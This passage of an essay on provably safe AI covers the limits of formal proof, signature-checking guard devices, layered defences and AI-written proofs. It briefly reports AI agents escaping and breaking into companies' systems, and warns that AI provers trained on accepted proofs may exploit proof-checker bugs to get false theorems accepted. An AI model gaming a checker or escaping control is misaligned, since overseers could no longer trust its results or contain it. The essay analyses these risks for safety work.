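Finiteness can also weaken the link between truth and proof. A design might require that every memory cell pass its contents to some cell and that no two cells pass theirs to the same one. If the device has finitely many cells, every cell must receive something. But first-order logic can't prove this from the rule alone, because the rule also fits an infinite row in which each cell passes its contents to the next and the first cell receives nothing. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no system of rules can prove exactly the statements that are true in all finite cases. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses this theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify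 the safety of a highly capable AGI across all finite hardware configurations.

Such results restrict general methods but still allow proofs about particular machines. In the example, the designer only has to add an axiom that fixes the number of cells. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, makes the same point about Rice's theorem, which rules out a procedure that decides a property of arbitrary programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is still easy to predict. Omohundro similarly answers that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, since they can design systems with verification in mind.

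### Proofs too long to find

Listing every state of a device quickly becomes impossible as its memory grows. A guard device with 64 kilobytes of memory has 524,288 bits and therefore $2^{524{,}288}$ possible states, a number with about 158,000 digits. Designers need a shorter argument, such as showing that a rule holds at the start and that every step preserves it.

A safe machine may have no short proof of its safety. Deciding whether a compactly described machine can reach a forbidden state is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory and unlimited time. If every safe machine had a reasonably short proof of its safety, the problem classes NP and PSPACE would be the same, which most complexity theorists doubt.

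Some devices may therefore be safe even though nobody will ever prove it. The certificate signer that Athalye verified was as secure before he finished the proof as after, but the proof gave people more reason to trust it. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro's argument about trust is better than their argument from Gödel.

### Violations that nobody can find

A violation can also exist that no attacker is likely to find. For each start command, one of the $2^{128}$ possible seals is correct, so an attacker could in principle guess it. "No unsigned order ever runs" is therefore false as an absolute claim, and the guard device is unsafe by the first step of the 2023 argument. But the second step fails because a correct guess is so unlikely, and the security bound $\varepsilon$ allows for that small chance.

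Even requiring a bound that holds for every attacker can be too strict. Most signature schemes sign a hash of the message, not the message itself. A 256-bit hash has about $10^{77}$ possible values, while there are more than $10^{180}$ DNA sequences of 300 letters, so many pairs of sequences must share a hash. An attacker who knew such a pair, one harmless and one dangerous, could ask the authority to sign the first and use the signature to run the second.

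For any two inputs with the same hash, there is a tiny program that just prints them. The claim that no fast program can print such a pair is therefore false and can't be proved. But the program helps an attacker only if someone can find the pair, which takes about $2^{128}$ attempts with a good hash function, or 11 trillion years at $10^{18}$ attempts per second. Cryptographers avoid the false claim in their theorems by fixing the attacker first and then choosing the hash function at random from a large family.

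Omohundro has since made a less strict version of the argument, writing that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, so one without a proof is probably unsafe. The escape of OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face attack supports this engineering claim, but the claim is less convincing for a device with one cable and one short rule.

### The signatures inside the contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts may themselves check digital signatures, whose security rests on hardness assumptions. Gödel raised a related question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, recounted in 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). He considered a machine that could find a proof of length $n$ in about $n$ or $n^2$ steps, and thought it could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

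This was an early form of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly find any answer they can quickly check. Safety proofs and forged signatures are both answers of this kind. If P equalled NP and someone found a practical method, AI could find any reasonably short safety proof, but it could also forge the authority's signature. The 2023 proposal relies on safety proofs being easy to find and signatures staying hard to forge, which is consistent as long as designers choose systems whose safety is easy to prove.

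Nobody has proved that digital signatures will resist forgery by efficient attackers. A general proof of this for even one signature scheme would also prove that P and NP differ. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on 28 November that the P versus NP problem was still open. It quotes the cryptographer Nicky Mouha as saying that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

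Two recent results came close to the question without settling it:

- **Algebraic formulas.** On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. The standard example compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. For the table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Determinants of large tables are easy to compute, but permanents are not. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, this does not imply that P and NP differ, though the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now feels that a proof of that may not be far off.
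- **Logical puzzles.** In October, OpenAI announced a refutation, checked step by step in Lean, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a certain family of logical puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. *Another AI Breakthrough* reports that the result does not break existing encryption. OpenAI's president still thought that P and NP probably differ, while Ryan Williams of MIT, who is organising experts' review of the result, said that computer scientists should give more weight to the possibility that they don't.

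Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that digital signatures are secure. It would show that the hardest problems in NP are hard, but Forgacs points out in *AI, kvantové počítače a budúcnosť krypta* that the problems behind RSA and Bitcoin are not among them. A signature scheme also needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be secure, whereas P and NP would differ even if only rare cases of a problem were hard.

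By the standard of 2023, a guard device that checks signatures has no safety proof, and an AGI may well find a way in. Its designers must either accept the drawbacks of one-time secret numbers or rely on evidence, mainly that many capable people have tried and failed to break the signature scheme.

That evidence can mislead, as Tegmark and Omohundro warned. Basu and Sabin report that Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI companies held important unpublished results in cryptography. A few days later, a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI* reported that AI companies had privately disclosed unknown weaknesses in current encryption, and that the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, had urged immediate upgrades. Government agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat to cryptography.

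### Proof as one layer among several

Some supporters of formal methods never accepted that proof had to be sufficient. One researcher who promotes these methods for AI security described them in 2025 as one slice of Swiss cheese, a common image for layered defences that each have holes but together let little through. In this view, a proof shows that a program meets its specification but leaves a gap between the specification and the world, and attackers can still use side channels. The researcher still wanted much more verification, both to harden ordinary infrastructure and to build interfaces through which an AI could act only after proving that its code met a specification. By the researcher's account, Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world than fully adopt layered defence.

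Adding a layer of protection can reduce risk even if the layer is unproven. Suppose an attack on a guard device succeeds through a software bug 1% of the time and through a side channel 0.1% of the time. Proving the software correct reduces the total from 1.1% to 0.1%, and no further proof about the software can reduce it more. A separate screening service that catches nine in ten of the remaining attacks would reduce it to 0.01%, even if nobody had proved anything about the service.

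The calculation treats the layers as independent, but a clever adversary would look for a single attack that passes through both. If an AGI were sure to find a hole in every layer, more layers would only slow it down. Delay has some value, because an alarm in the first layer gives people time to act before the attacker gets through the second. But the case for layers is strongest if some of them have no hole the attacker can find, and a proof is one of the best ways to make such a layer.

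Hatfield-Dodds goes further and regards safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and institutions around a machine. *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. For the guard device, the desired property might be "nobody makes harmful DNA", the specification "no unsigned order runs", the implementation the program and circuit, and the reality the box in the laboratory. A formal proof usually connects the specification to the implementation. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent their time directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used testing tool that skips the specification and checks programs against desired properties with random inputs. He still wants formal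 verification as part of a portfolio.

Hatfield-Dodds recommends Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, on safety as a system property, and Tegmark and Omohundro call the same book excellent. Tegmark and Omohundro also include social systems in their definition of a provably compliant system, but the two sides disagree about whether proofs can extend that far. For the guard device, Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger argument, since a proof about the device cannot stop a laboratory from buying a second synthesiser without one. But random tests would be a poor substitute for a proof of the signature check, because an attacker needs only one input that the tests missed.

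### Whether AI's help comes too late

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do most of the proving. Dickson agreed that AI would probably help with proofs, but thought the hardest work was producing the models and specifications. He reasoned that an AGI would at first be about as capable as a human expert. Experts had spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without producing the models that the proposal needs, so even a thousand times more expert labour might not be enough. He concluded that AI would provide major help against serious AI threats only once it was superintelligent, if at all, by which time it would be too late.

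Dickson supports this by citing Tegmark and Omohundro's admission, in their 2023 paper, that one strategy might work only after someone had built AGI. But they were discussing an AI that converts its own black-box knowledge into code. A guard device doesn't need that, because people can write its rule themselves.

Proof writing has become easy sooner than either side could count on. Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof of that theorem fills about 15,000 pages.

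Proofs about software have followed the same course. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at one kind of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write both the program and its proof, it succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% of the time in Lean.

A few months later, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompression recovers the original data for any input under a gigabyte. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, also describes ten AI agents that built a small programming language in one weekend, with 52 theorems about it and five optimisations that they proved correct. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, wrote none of the code.

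Cryptographic software in Windows now has such proofs too. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how the company verifies code as its engineers write it:

1. A tool called Aeneas translates the engineers' code from the programming language Rust into Lean.
2. People and AI agents write a formal specification that follows the published standard almost line by line.
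3. Agents write much of the proof that the translated code always gives the result that the specification requires.
4. Lean checks the proof, and engineers see a summary of what it covers and assumes.

Microsoft has released complete proofs for SHA-3, a hash function, and ML-KEM, a key-exchange method that should resist quantum computers. The verified code already runs in test versions of Windows. The company is extending the work to ML-DSA, a signature scheme that a guard device could use.

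These proofs are about software. Where the code uses special processor instructions, Microsoft relies partly on small, human-reviewed models of those instructions, so a chip that behaved differently would invalidate the proof. AI should be able to write similar proofs about circuit descriptions, since these are also formal texts with exact meanings. Dickson was therefore too pessimistic about the digital part of the guard device. AI help with proofs arrived before superintelligence, though in the same year as AI agents that broke into real companies' systems.

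### Trusting a proof that an AI wrote

Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AGI can prove a mathematical falsehood, but an AGI may be able to make a faulty checker accept one. The two bugs that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 would have allowed this. An accidental error in a proof is unlikely to hit such a bug, but training an AI by rewarding accepted proofs also rewards exploiting one. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom de Moura quotes, warns that this kind of training is very good at finding back doors. If the prover can exploit the checker, an accepted proof is no evidence that the theorem is true, because the prover could get a false theorem accepted just as easily.

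Running several independent checkers makes this harder. Root.cz reports that Anthropic's proof about VP and VNP passed three checkers. But different tools can still miss the same problem. De Moura mentions an inconsistency in an earlier verification of Rabia, a protocol that helps computers agree on shared data. Two tools had failed to reveal it, and researchers found it with a third, built on Lean.

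The guard device has an advantage here because it checks only signatures while in use, so its designers need the proof checker only before they build it. If someone later finds a bug in the checker, the designers can fix it and rerun the old proofs within hours or days. A GPU that accepts software based on a proof would contain the checker inside its sealed case, and an attacker could exploit a bug in it until every GPU had received an update.

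### Specifications and physical models

AI has also made some specifications easier to write. Microsoft's agents help to draft them, and engineers can run a draft on official test examples to catch mistakes. This requires a published standard to copy. The guard device's designers could specify the signature check this way, but no standard covers who should be able to authorise an order.

People also still have to read the result, which de Moura considers the human part of the job. The zlib theorem, for example, guarantees that decompression restores the original data, but a program that copied its input without compressing it would satisfy the same theorem. 凤凰网 raises a similar concern about Anthropic's proof on VP and VNP. Lean checked every step in 73,000 lines, but a person must confirm that the theorem in the file is the one in the paper.

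Physical models have not become easier to produce in the same way, because they need measurements as well as reasoning. Researchers had to test real memory chips to find the RowPress results, which nobody could have derived from a data sheet. AI can suggest experiments and analyse the results, and robots may eventually run many more experiments. But if a proof assumes that a temperature sensor stays accurate for ten years, testing that directly takes ten years, however many AI agents work on it. Engineers can age a sensor faster by heating it, but the proof then needs another physical assumption, about how heat ages the sensor.
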